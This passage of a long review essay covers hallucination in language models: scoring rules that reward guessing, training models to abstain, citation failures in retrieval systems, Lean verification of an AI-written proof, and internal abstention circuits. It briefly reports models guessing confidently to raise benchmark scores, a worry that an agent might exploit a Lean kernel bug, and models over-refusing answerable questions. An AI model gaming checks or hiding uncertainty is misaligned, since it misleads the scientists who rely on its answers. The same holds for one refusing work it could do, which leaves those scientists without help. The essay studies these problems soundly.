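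Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the theorem in 2024 that did not cover questions or abstention. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations and found that errors rose roughly in proportion to the singleton rate. They then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations. This is consistent with the theorem, because greater miscalibration (δ) lowers the bound.

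The theorem assumes that users' questions cover the same topics as the training text, in the same proportions. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails. It will often fail for scientists, who tend to ask about obscure topics.

The bound applies to pretrained models, not to finished assistants, because post-training can deliberately make δ large. The preprint describes a program that answers what it can using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. GPT-4 also became less calibrated during post-training, according to charts OpenAI published in 2023. In a talk about the research, Vempala said post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. That is true, but a program that abstains on almost everything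 would also reach zero, so we can't infer from the theorem how useful an assistant without hallucinations could be.

Both people who think hallucination is inherent and people who think developers can fix it can therefore accept this theorem. The two groups disagree about how much post-training can achieve.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability q of being right, a guess scores q points on average and "I don't know" scores none, so guessing is better however small q is. Retrieval doesn't change this, because a model whose search finds nothing still scores higher on average by guessing.

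Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from popular leaderboards, the public rankings of models. All except WildBench gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". Separate tests for hallucination exist, but a model that does well on those by abstaining scores lower on the more prominent tests. A calibration score wouldn't solve the problem either, because a model that answered every question wrongly and reported 0% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated.

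Examiners have long discouraged guessing by taking off points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns q − (1 − q)L on average, and abstaining still earns 0. Answering is better when q(1 + L) is greater than L, which means when q is above

t = L/(1 + L)

When a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer makes it worth answering only above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. With a penalty of 1, OpenAI's published figures give o4-mini −51 points per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4, although o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone.

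No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a wrong capacity limit for a lift could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. For a penalty of 1, the question would state that a wrong answer loses a point and that the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. A developer could then use one test to check whether a model guesses when guessing is harmless and abstains when it isn't.

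Stating the rule also helps distinguish caution from ignorance. In the researchers' own run of SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions and answered 16.0% correctly, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly. With an instruction in the questions to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, so the cautious model had at least as much knowledge.

The same figures confirm that GPT-5-mini abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. It was right on about 43% of the questions it answered in the first run. If those answers stayed much the same in the second run, only about 9% of its additional guesses were right. Because this compares one model with itself, it is stronger evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov than the comparison with o4-mini.

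### Stating the penalty

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on four leading models to see how scoring affects the case for it. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers to each question agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The table compares accuracy under the usual scoring with the score when a wrong answer lost 1 point and the question stated that rule.

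| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Penalised score without check | Penalised score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the check for all four models if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it if they used the penalised score. Most of this reversal comes from applying the penalty rather than telling the models about it. When the researchers subtracted points without telling Gemini 3 Pro, the check still raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52.

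Announcing the penalty also made the models more careful on their own. Without the check, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.22 when it did. But the models didn't adjust nearly enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The check also performed better when the stated penalty was zero, but the procedure differed. In that case the instructions told the model never to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers.

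These results show that accuracy scores can make a useful remedy look harmful. The experiment doesn't test the claim that such scores are the reason hallucination persists, which depends on how companies make decisions. Kalai and colleagues support that claim by pointing out that Google and OpenAI publish results on the same accuracy-based tests when they release models. Some practice has already changed. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

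The researchers ran the models on default settings and didn't intend a controlled comparison between them. They note that real users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, so ordinary questions are closer to everyday use than open rubrics are. They also caution that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained ignores how serious an error is and leaves no room for a hedge such as "I would guess". Hedges matter in scientific writing because a literature review may contain two hundred claims, and its reader needs to know which are doubtful.

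### Training models to abstain

Other researchers have used this kind of scoring as a reward in training. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained the same model with +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including abstaining.

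Their training method, GRPO, has the model respond to each question several times and reinforces the responses that score above the group's average. If one response abstains and another invents an answer, the simpler reward gives both −1, so the model doesn't learn to prefer abstaining. The three-way reward scores abstaining higher. In their runs, the model soon almost stopped abstaining when trained with the simpler reward.

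Averaged over four tests with retrieval, the three-way reward led to 18.8% wrong answers and 44.4% right ones, while the simpler reward led to 47.7% wrong and 52.2% right. If the second model had abstained at random as often as the first, only about 33% of its responses would have been right. Before either kind of training, the model got 54.1% wrong and 37.7% right. Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so the text it learned from can't explain their different results. This is the best evidence that post-training choices strongly affect hallucination, although the three-way reward also led to fewer right answers than the simpler one.

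Two other projects support this view. A model trained with the reward method in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 27.5% in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but kept its original accuracy when it had to answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues found that changing the reward for abstaining shifted the balance between accuracy and hallucination.

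Training with a fixed penalty for errors suits a model to only one level of risk. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained separate models with different penalties to suit different levels of risk. They also found that leading models rarely abstained on school mathematics problems, even when the penalty for an error was 100 points. A single model that follows whatever penalty the user states, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would be more convenient.

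Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train such a model and failed. They put a randomly chosen confidence threshold in each question and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was, even when the instructions set no penalty.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to how GRPO scales rewards. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If one response in a group of four is wrong and the other three abstain, a penalty of 1 gives rewards of −1, 0, 0 and 0, and the wrong answer gets a training signal of −1.73. With a penalty of 9, the wrong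 answer's reward is −9, but the standard deviation is also nine times larger, so the signal is still −1.73. The size of the penalty has no effect on the signal in any group with only two different rewards, and most groups had one or two.

He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on, because both made training unstable. The resulting 4-billion-parameter model responded to the stated target. When the target increased from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

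The method helped least with obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, the average shortfall from the requested accuracy was 0.381, against 0.389 for ordinary training. The model abstained more often, which halved its losses on a score that penalises errors, but most of the answers it gave were still wrong. He and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of relevant knowledge, which leaves it few correct answers to separate from wrong ones. But a scientist would want the model to abstain when it lacks knowledge, so the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to ask such a model about obscure facts.

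Penalties can also make a model too cautious. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. On a test set of 500 easy questions, the typical probability that the model would answer one fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. The model could still answer 94–97% of them correctly when the researchers forced it to.

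Che and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's tendency to answer being partly shared across questions, so penalties on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones. Once it hardly ever answers, it earns few rewards for being right and has almost nothing to learn from. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back toward its original behaviour, but this pull weakens at the same rate. Meanwhile, the average reward rises toward zero, so the training curve seems to show progress. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, also collapsed and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

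*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar "abstention trap" with a fixed three-way reward. Wei and colleagues did not encounter it. Che and colleagues point out that Wei and colleagues used a penalty of only 1, and that their training questions may have been easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than abstaining.

The most promising alternative is to have the model answer every question and report its confidence, then have software withhold the doubtful answers. Wu and colleagues turned to this when their first method failed. If the model reports confidence p, it earns a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. When its true chance of being right is q, the average reward is 2pq − p². This is highest when p equals q, so honest reporting earns the highest average reward. The model also earns more by being right more often.

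Wu and colleagues trained a model this way on mathematics only and tested it on SimpleQA. Its calibration error, a measure of the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.82 to 0.46, while its accuracy stayed at about 6%. Some of the skill therefore carried over to a subject it hadn't practised, but the error was still large, and GPT-5's was 0.10.

Che and colleagues also recommend this approach. In their experiments, they read confidence from the model's internal activity, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model became more accurate and better calibrated while answering more questions. They didn't test confidence stated in words, which is what most users would see.

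All these experiments used small models, with at most 30 billion parameters, and mostly short questions whose answers a program can check. They show that rewarding abstention can cut false answers by more than half, but not yet that it works for long scientific texts, where nobody has a list of right answers to train on.

### Cultural defaults as decisions

A similar argument applies to cultural bias, although Kalai and colleagues don't make it. Developers decide how much text to include from each language, whom to hire as raters, and what the assistant does when a question doesn't specify a culture. If these decisions cause the bias, developers could reduce it by changing them.

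The argument is most persuasive for factual knowledge. Suppose that 5% of a model's training examples about French towns state facts that appear only once in the training data, compared with 60% of those about Laotian towns. The singleton bound then implies far more errors about Laos after pretraining. A developer could pay to digitise Laotian newspapers or give existing Laotian text more weight. For some languages, though, there is little text to add, and that shortage is not the result of a developer's decision.

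Raters are easier to change. A company that hires only Americans to compare answers about family duties will probably train American preferences into its assistant, but it could also hire Kenyans and Indonesians. It would then have to decide what to do when the raters disagree, since averaging their ratings might produce an assistant whose answers match nobody's views.

When a user asks whether grown children should support their parents without naming a country, the assistant's default determines whether it gives one answer, describes how views differ or asks where the user lives. Naming the country resembles stating the penalty in an open rubric, because both tell the model what the user wants. But a stated penalty also gives the model a definite rule, to answer when its confidence is above t and abstain when it is below. Naming Indonesia gives it no such rule, because Indonesians disagree,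 and a researcher simulating a survey needs the model to reproduce that disagreement in the right proportions.

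## The view that errors will remain but can be caught

The model that He and colleagues trained to meet a stated confidence target was still wrong on most of the obscure questions it answered. Even if better training later reduces such errors, a scientist who asks a model for an obscure fact today has to check the answer. Some researchers think a fallible model could still be useful if scientists checked its work the way they already check for mistakes by students, colleagues and instruments. How well this works depends on the check. A program can verify every step of a formal proof, but the only check on a literature review before publication may be a tired reader, who could miss a false sentence.

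### Collaborator or tool

Three of the four groups in the exchange edited by Binz and colleagues hold some version of this view. Eric Schulz and his co-authors, who compare a model to a research assistant, see no need for new rules because scientists already have a duty to check information from any source and authors are responsible for what they publish. The group reports that drafts, code and summaries in their own labs improved after they adopted language models, though they admit this experience may be biased. They used GPT-4 to write the first draft of their contribution from meeting notes.

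Marco Marelli and his co-authors accept that scientists may use language models if they check the output, but reject the comparison with an assistant. A supervisor can ask a student to explain a mistake and expect the student to learn from it. With a model, they write, nobody understands why it makes errors or when it will make them. A supervisor who knows that a student is careless with units can concentrate on the units, but someone who doesn't know where a model is likely to fail has to check everything. Marelli's group advises scientists to choose their quality criteria and verification methods before they start, as programmers do, and to publish their prompts and the model's responses where they can. They oppose a ban because they expect that scientists would then use the models secretly.

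Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman also think current systems need oversight. They want AI to remain a tool even if it becomes reliable, because only people can take responsibility for decisions. They would reserve both the choice of research problems and understanding for humans. They think basic science has missed its goal if a system predicts nature correctly but nobody learns why its predictions work, so in their view a result could pass every check and still be incomplete.

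### Formal proof

Mathematics has the strongest check. In Lean, a theorem's statement and its proof are both computer code, and a small program called the kernel checks the proof.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without sleeping. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

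They had confirmed four things. The formal statement was right, because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had vetted it. The code compiled, as dozens of people reported. Two independent tools found that the code proved exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib. Finally, several separately written checkers accepted an exported copy of the proof, which kept any malicious code in the original files from interfering. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks as they ran. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that simply assumes its conclusion.

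The communities used several checkers because a kernel is software and can have bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), says AI agents have become very good at finding these bugs. Lean now comes with con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, provided set theory is consistent. De Moura says it is still "not bulletproof" because the compiler that builds it could have a bug, so it comes with a version in a second programming language. Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug instead of proving the theorem. Con-leche's developer, Breitner (2026), reports in *Riemann con leche* having seen no agent try this without being told to.

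Humans still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant. A post on the mathematicians' blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean refers to "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That error would be noticed because nobody could prove the theorem. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the statement assumes a condition that no number can meet, the theorem is trivially true and Lean's kernel will accept a proof of it.

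The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because Mathlib already contained the statement. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. For the classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system has proved in Lean, the definitions that matter fill about 5,600 lines, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. A Lean file may also prove less than a reader assumes. OpenAI published 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

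This kind of checking is becoming more accessible. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now formally verify their own papers. Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof, they were still awaiting work that would explain its new ideas, so Botvinick and Gershman would consider the mathematics unfinished.

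### Running code and repeating experiments

Code can run without crashing even when the analysis is badly chosen, so a better test is to run it on a problem with a known answer. Suppose a model writes code to estimate how much a drug lowers blood pressure. The scientist can invent data for 1,000 patients in which the drug lowers it by 5 points on average, and see whether the code returns about 5. If it returns 9, the analysis is wrong. Such tests cover only the cases someone thought of. If the invented patients all turned up for every appointment, the test won't show that the code mishandles missing visits.

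Testing a claim by experiment checks it against the world instead of other text, so it can expose errors that the whole literature shares. It can also be slow. A chemist might try a suggested catalyst in an afternoon, but a claim about childhood diet and heart disease could take decades to test.

Results are harder to reproduce when a language model is part of the method. Schulz and his co-authors could not reproduce some of their own results while revising a paper, probably because the company had since changed its model. They cite Yax and colleagues, who had the same problem with ChatGPT and GPT-4 after three months. They propose using open models, which scientists can run on their own computers and identify by version. This lets other people reproduce and study an error, though it doesn't make the answers more accurate.

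### How retrieval works

Most scientific claims are neither theorems nor programs, and readers check them by following citations. This check is almost useless when a model answers from memory. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that when GPT-4o was asked for references, 78–90% of the titles it gave did not exist. The paper's own system, also called OpenScholar, uses retrieval. Ai2, which built the system with the University of Washington, announced in *Now in Nature* (2026) that Nature had accepted the research for publication.

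OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers, split into about 234 million passages of up to 250 words. A small neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The network does the same to the user's question, and OpenScholar fetches the 100 passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Keyword and web searches add more papers.

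This first search is fast but crude, because the network processed each passage without the question as input. A second network therefore processes the question together with each candidate passage and scores the passage's relevance. The system allows at most three passages from any one paper and gives some extra weight to highly cited papers. For questions that need several papers, it passes the top ten passages to a language model.

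The model writes an answer in which each citation points to a particular passage. It then writes up to three comments on its own draft, such as that one kind of result is missing, searches again if necessary, and revises. Finally, it checks whether the passages support the claims that need support, and adds missing citations. Revision doesn't always help. When the researchers used this procedure to make training data, their grading model chose the first draft over the final one about 20% of the time.

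The OpenScholar paper scored citations from 0 to 100, based on whether the statements that need support have it and whether each citation contributes to that support. On questions that needed several papers, GPT-4o without retrieval scored below 1. Versions of OpenScholar scored between 37.5 and 63.1, depending on the language model and the subject. Retrieval made it possible to check the answers, but many faults remained.

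### Where retrieval fails

Sometimes the search finds nothing relevant. The right paper may be behind a paywall, too recent, or worded differently from the question. The model still receives the ten highest-ranked passages, even if none is relevant, and may misread one of them or answer from its training data. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* warns of summaries that reflect a model's training data instead of the papers it retrieved. The answer is equally fluent whether or not the search succeeded, so users may not notice the failure unless the system also displays the passages.

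More often, the source is real and on the right subject but doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on 130 questions. Software then opened every link, and another model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the sentence that cited it. These are the percentages for four of the models:

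| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

A glance at the linked page will therefore nearly always reassure a reader, often wrongly. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that the models mix up facts when combining too many pages.

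These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The judging model counted a claim as unsupported when it was merely uncertain. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may not have applied to some of them. Other tests give better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which 78% of citations by OpenAI's research assistant supported their claims, as did 94% of those by Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The tests differ too much in their questions and scoring to yield a single error rate. But even at 94%, a review with 200 citations would contain about twelve that don't support its claims.

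Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for where such errors arise in three open-source research assistants. In these systems, one copy of a model searches, another takes notes and a third assembles the report. They compared sampled sentences from each stage with the material that stage had received. Where a model summarised one document at a time, between 0.9% and 14.9% of the sentences had a fault. In AI-Q, one stage summarised all the documents from a search together, and 62% of its sentences had a fault. The systems use different models, which may explain part of the gap, and the faults include missing citations as well as false statements. The model that judged the sentences agreed with human annotators on only 76% of a small sample. Still, the gap is large enough that a scientist with ten papers to summarise should probably ask for ten separate summaries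 and combine them personally.

The researchers also tried two fixes. They told the model that assembles the report not to use uncited information, and they gave it extracts from the sources instead of another model's notes. The share of claims with adequate citations rose by only 5 percentage points.

A summary can also claim more than its source. Suppose a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in 60 men under 40 over six weeks, and the summary says that the drug lowers blood pressure. The trial did find a reduction, but the summary omits its limits, which a doctor would need to know before giving the drug to a woman of 75. Hirsch and colleagues count a sentence that its source only partly supports as a hallucination. They also test whether an extract has lost context that it needs, and found this in 3.8% of AI-Q's extracts and 6.4% of a second system's. Even a sentence copied word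 for word can overstate a finding if the restriction was in the sentence before it.

Software can catch some of these faults. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a study by Shin and colleagues, who had three models with web search write 270 reviews on cardiology. Between 11.5% and 29.6% of the references were faulty, depending on the model. In most of the faulty ones, the identifying number belonged to a different article. An automatic check based on a language model found 60 of 62 faulty references in a test set and wrongly flagged only about 3 of the 208 sound ones. If it did as well on the worst model's references, about 1.3% of those that passed would be faulty, compared with 29.6% before the check. The check is strong at matching references to articles, but judging whether an article supports a subtle claim is harder, as the 76% agreement in Hirsch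 and colleagues' study suggests.

### Human reading

People have to catch the errors that software misses. Emily Bender and her co-authors doubt that people are good at this. They argue that readers make sense of fluent text by reflex and so find it hard to judge whether to believe it. The view that checking is enough depends on scientists' ability to check a model's output, but Bender and her co-authors pointed out that, when they wrote, no published study had measured how long this takes scientists or how accurately they do it under pressure.

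OpenScholar's evaluation offers slight evidence that they are right to worry. Sixteen scientists compared its answers with answers written by experts. They preferred the version built on an 8-billion-parameter model over the experts' answers 51% of the time, and the version built on GPT-4o 70% of the time. On the same questions, the GPT-4o version had the lower citation score, 37.5 against 42.8. The scientists were judging whole answers and may have had good reasons for their preference, such as better coverage, but their preference was evidently not a measure of citation accuracy.

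People also make mistakes, even when they check carefully. In a user study of *SciDaSynth*, a tool based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that extracts data from papers, researchers worked faster with the tool and about as accurately as without it. Their accuracy was below 90% in both cases, although the questions were simple. This partly supports Schulz's group, since researchers without the tool did no better, but it also means that a human check cannot guarantee a correct dataset.

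Marelli's group warn that checking a text may use up the time saved by generating it. The experts who wrote answers for OpenScholar's test took an average of 56 minutes per answer, including the search for papers. If a generated answer has fifteen citations and it takes four minutes to open each paper and find the relevant passage, checking takes an hour. The scientist then saves no time, though they may learn of papers that an ordinary search would have missed.

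A scientist who checks a few randomly chosen claims can expose a review with many errors, but will usually find none in a review where 5% of the claims are false. With ten checks, the chance of finding no error is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Spot checks work better when the scientist picks the claims on which the conclusion depends.

### Bias without a false sentence

All these checks examine one step, one program or one claim at a time, so cultural bias can survive all of them. A review of research on how parents discipline children might draw 45 of its 50 studies from North America and Europe. Every citation could be real and every summary accurate, and readers would still get a mistaken idea of how most of the world's parents behave. The fault is in the selection of studies, and someone can detect it only by counting how many come from each region and comparing those counts with the research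 that was available.

Retrieval could reduce cultural bias or worsen it. *Automating the practice of science*, a 2025 article in PNAS, reports the argument that models can read papers in many languages and so help counter the dominance of Western perspectives. This is possible, and few human reviewers could read in as many languages, but a system has to find those papers first. OpenScholar prefers highly cited work, which favours communities that are already prominent, and Marelli's group fear this kind of distortion.

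Simulated survey respondents pose the same problem, because no single answer is false and researchers can check the proportions of answers only by surveying real people.

### Which sciences have strong checks

Mathematics has the strongest checks, followed by the parts of computer science where researchers can prove a program correct or test it on cases with known answers. In laboratory sciences such as chemistry and molecular biology, researchers can test a model's suggestions by experiment, so a false one wastes materials and time but can be kept out of the literature. Some suggestions in medicine, ecology and climate science can also be tested, but for others a test would take decades or be unethical. History, law and much of sociology depend mainly on people reading sources closely.

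How well errors can be caught often depends more on the task than on the discipline, though. A mathematician whose proof has passed Lean still needs to read the papers that a model cited in the introduction. A historian can test a program that counts words in an archive as strictly as an engineer would. A chemist who asks a model to review forty years of work on a catalyst can check the result no more strictly than a historian could check a similar review, unless the chemist repeats the experiments.

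## Do models register what they do not know?

Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument that hallucination is inherent depends on the premise that nothing inside a language model distinguishes a missing fact from any other weak pattern. If they are right, only outside checks will catch a model's hallucinations. But if a model has a usable internal signal that it lacks a fact, many hallucinations happen because the model doesn't use that signal, and developers should be able to train them away. The signal only has to differ measurably between the questions a model will get right and the ones it will get wrong, which doesn't require anything like human self-awareness.

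### Asking the same question ten times

The easiest place to look is in the answers. A model that has learned a fact usually repeats it, while one that lacks it tends to vary, as the chatbot did when it gave three titles for Kalai's dissertation. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure. They ask a model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Software then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. In the simpler version of the method, if p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

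H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose a historian asks a model ten times when a minor chemist was born, and six answers give 1871, three give 1874 and one gives 1869. The entropy is H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give 2.30. Software can withhold an answer when the entropy is above a chosen limit.

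Researchers usually judge such measures by their AUROC, the probability that the measure is higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tests, semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true. The models tested are now well out of date, but the two-answer check that raised the penalised scores of four leading models in 2026 relies on the same sign.

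Semantic entropy does not detect an error that a model repeats consistently. If a model has learned the myth about the brain, it will probably state it ten times out of ten, and the entropy will be 0. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure for arbitrary errors and warn that it doesn't help with systematic ones. The measure also raises false alarms. In one of their examples, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, and the software treated these as different meanings.

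*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) shows how a consistent error can get past a more elaborate check. Hintsanen's software blocked answers that scored badly on a combination of agreement between samples, stability when the question was reworded, and overlap with the supplied text. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini should have abstained on questions where two supplied sources contradicted each other, but the software let 70% of their answers through because the models consistently answered from one source. The test included only ten such questions. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped all of these errors, so the models could respond to the conflict even though their answers didn't vary. It also made them decline one in ten questions that they could have answered.

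### The familiar-name pathway

Repeated sampling shows that a model is guessing but not why it answered at all. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) investigates this question by examining the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The researchers broke this activity down into features, patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or weaken others.

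They found that declining to answer is this model's default. Any question from a user activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model toward saying that it lacks the information. Features for well-known people and topics suppress that group. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates these features, the default switches off and the model answers basketball. The name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model declines. To test this explanation, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin. It then answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

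The pathway can fail even when researchers don't interfere with it, if a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper that other people wrote. Karpathy's name had partly activated the features for known people. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper.

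This may help explain why models invent references so readily. Scientists often ask about authors whose names appear often in the training text, though few passages list their publications. The pathway is much better at detecting that a person is unfamiliar than that a particular fact about a familiar person is missing. But the evidence consists of a few case studies, so the share of hallucinations that start this way is unknown. Anthropic adds that, even on short questions, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and takes a few hours of human work per question.

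*Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, from the Montreal AI institute Mila, describes a different internal sign of hallucination. Mila's researchers found that as they fed models increasingly meaningless input, more of the models' internal concepts became active. They say they can use activity in the middle layers to predict a hallucination before the output appears, and can reduce hallucinations by suppressing some of the concepts, but this account gives no figures.

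### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a mechanism in ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three tests. One test includes questions with no definitive answer. Another pairs questions with passages, some of which don't contain the answer. The third contains questions that require several documents, and its creators removed one of the required documents for some questions.

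Nguyen and colleagues worked with the scores from which software calculates the probabilities of a model's first token. They listed the tokens that begin an abstention, such as the opening of "Don't know", and defined a margin:

margin = highest score of any other token − highest score of an abstaining token

A positive margin means the model is about to answer rather than abstain. In one example, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, which made the best answering token about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases.

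The mean AUROC of the margin was 0.811, which means that a randomly chosen answerable question would have a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time. The AUROC ranged from 0.640 to 0.913 across combinations of model and test, so all the models registered, to some degree, that information was missing. Yet the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

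To find the parts responsible, the researchers used the fact that a model's components add their outputs together. These components are attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position. The researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open all the gates and, in a separate run, to close them. The pressure moved the gates on irrelevant components but not those on components that mattered. A median of 5.2% of the components mattered, and the researchers call these the Commit-Abstain Circuit.

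Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers. Those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the accumulated push towards answering. This is nearly the opposite of the account of Claude, in which the model starts out inclined to decline and recognition removes that inclination. Differences in post-training or in method could explain the contrast. The division between the two kinds of component is also rough. When the researchers switched off the components that favour answering, many more decisions changed from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the other way (3.4%).

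A small added neural network, given the contributions of the circuit's components, raised the share of correct decisions about whether the model should answer from 69.2% to 81.4%. A similar network given randomly chosen components did no better than the models themselves. An existing detector that uses a model's full internal state averaged about 79%, so much of the signal is accessible without locating the circuit. Semantic entropy was barely better than chance on these tests, perhaps because a model can give the same unsupported answer every time.

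Most of the 12.2-point gain came from fewer unnecessary refusals. The models had wrongly declined 32.0% of the answerable questions, and the added network cut this to 12.7%. The published rates imply that half of the questions were unanswerable. If so, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered anyway fell only from about 30% to 25%. A stricter threshold would stop more false answers but also bring back some unnecessary refusals.

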